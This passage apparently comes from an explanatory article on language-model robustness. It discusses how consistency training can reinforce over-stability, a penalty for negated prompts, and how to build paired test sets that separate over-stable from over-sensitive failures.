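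The condition on J is meant to preserve the prompt's meaning, since a faithful paraphrase shouldn't make the correct answer much less likely. But it is a poor safeguard against over-stability because it uses the model's own response to measure meaning. Suppose the training example is 24 = 2p, with the answer 12, and δ makes the prompt's internal representation resemble that of 24 = 3p. If the model already distinguishes the two equations, the probability of 12 falls, the loss rises, and the condition excludes δ. If it doesn't, the probability of 12 stays high, the condition permits δ, and the outer loop trains the model to keep answering 12.

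The limit therefore protects distinctions that the model already makes, but it can reinforce the model's failure to make others. We don't know how often this happens, because a change to the model's internal numbers need not correspond to any real prompt. Fu and Barez's tests don't show this either. They use paraphrases and general benchmarks such as MMLU, where scores hardly changed, but they don't pair questions with slightly changed versions that have different meanings.

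Training on changed questions is a more direct safeguard. For messages whose meaning they had reversed, Niu and Bansal added a penalty that applies unless the old reply is sufficiently less likely after the altered message than after the original:

penalty = max(0, M + log P(old reply | altered message) − log P(old reply | original message))

M, the required difference, was set at 0.1. After training with negated messages, the first chatbot's match with the old replies on such messages fell from 6.06 to 5.01, as intended, and its score on normal messages didn't fall. The penalty discourages the old reply but doesn't teach the model a correct new one. When the new answer is known, as it is for 24 = 3p, developers can train on that answer instead.

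### What a paired test set would measure

A *paired test set* contains both equivalent rewordings and changed questions for each original. The table uses the answers of three invented models to show why a tester needs both.

| Model | 24 = 2p | Doubling prompt | 24 = 3p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| Over-sensitive | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Over-stable | 12 | 12 | 12 |

A test needs both prompts to identify the correct model, because the over-stable model also gets the doubling prompt right and the over-sensitive model also gets the 3p prompt right.

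The two error rates should also stay separate. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) uses seven kinds of rewritten maths problem. Six keep the original answer, and the seventh adds a contradictory premise, so the correct response is that no solution exists. The paper classifies a model's success on a problem as robust or spurious by its largest drop in accuracy across all seven kinds. Readers therefore can't tell from a "spurious" label whether the model failed on a harmless rewording or missed the contradiction.

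Testers also need to separate over-stability from difficulty. One way is to reword the changed question so that it no longer resembles the original. For the altered cowboy riddle, the tester could ask, "Someone arrives on a Friday and stays for three days. On which day do they leave?" If a model answers "Monday" here but answers the altered riddle by saying that the horse is called Friday, the altered riddle's resemblance to the famous one probably caused the error. If the model fails both, it may be unable to solve the problem.

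The equivalent and changed versions should share about the same number of words with the original. Otherwise, a model could do well by treating small edits as changes of question and large ones as harmless, or the reverse. The tester should also run each prompt several times to tell consistent errors from random ones. As Gardner and colleagues point out about contrast sets, failures can show that a model misreads certain changes, but a good score can't prove that it reads every change correctly, because no set covers enough of the possible edits.
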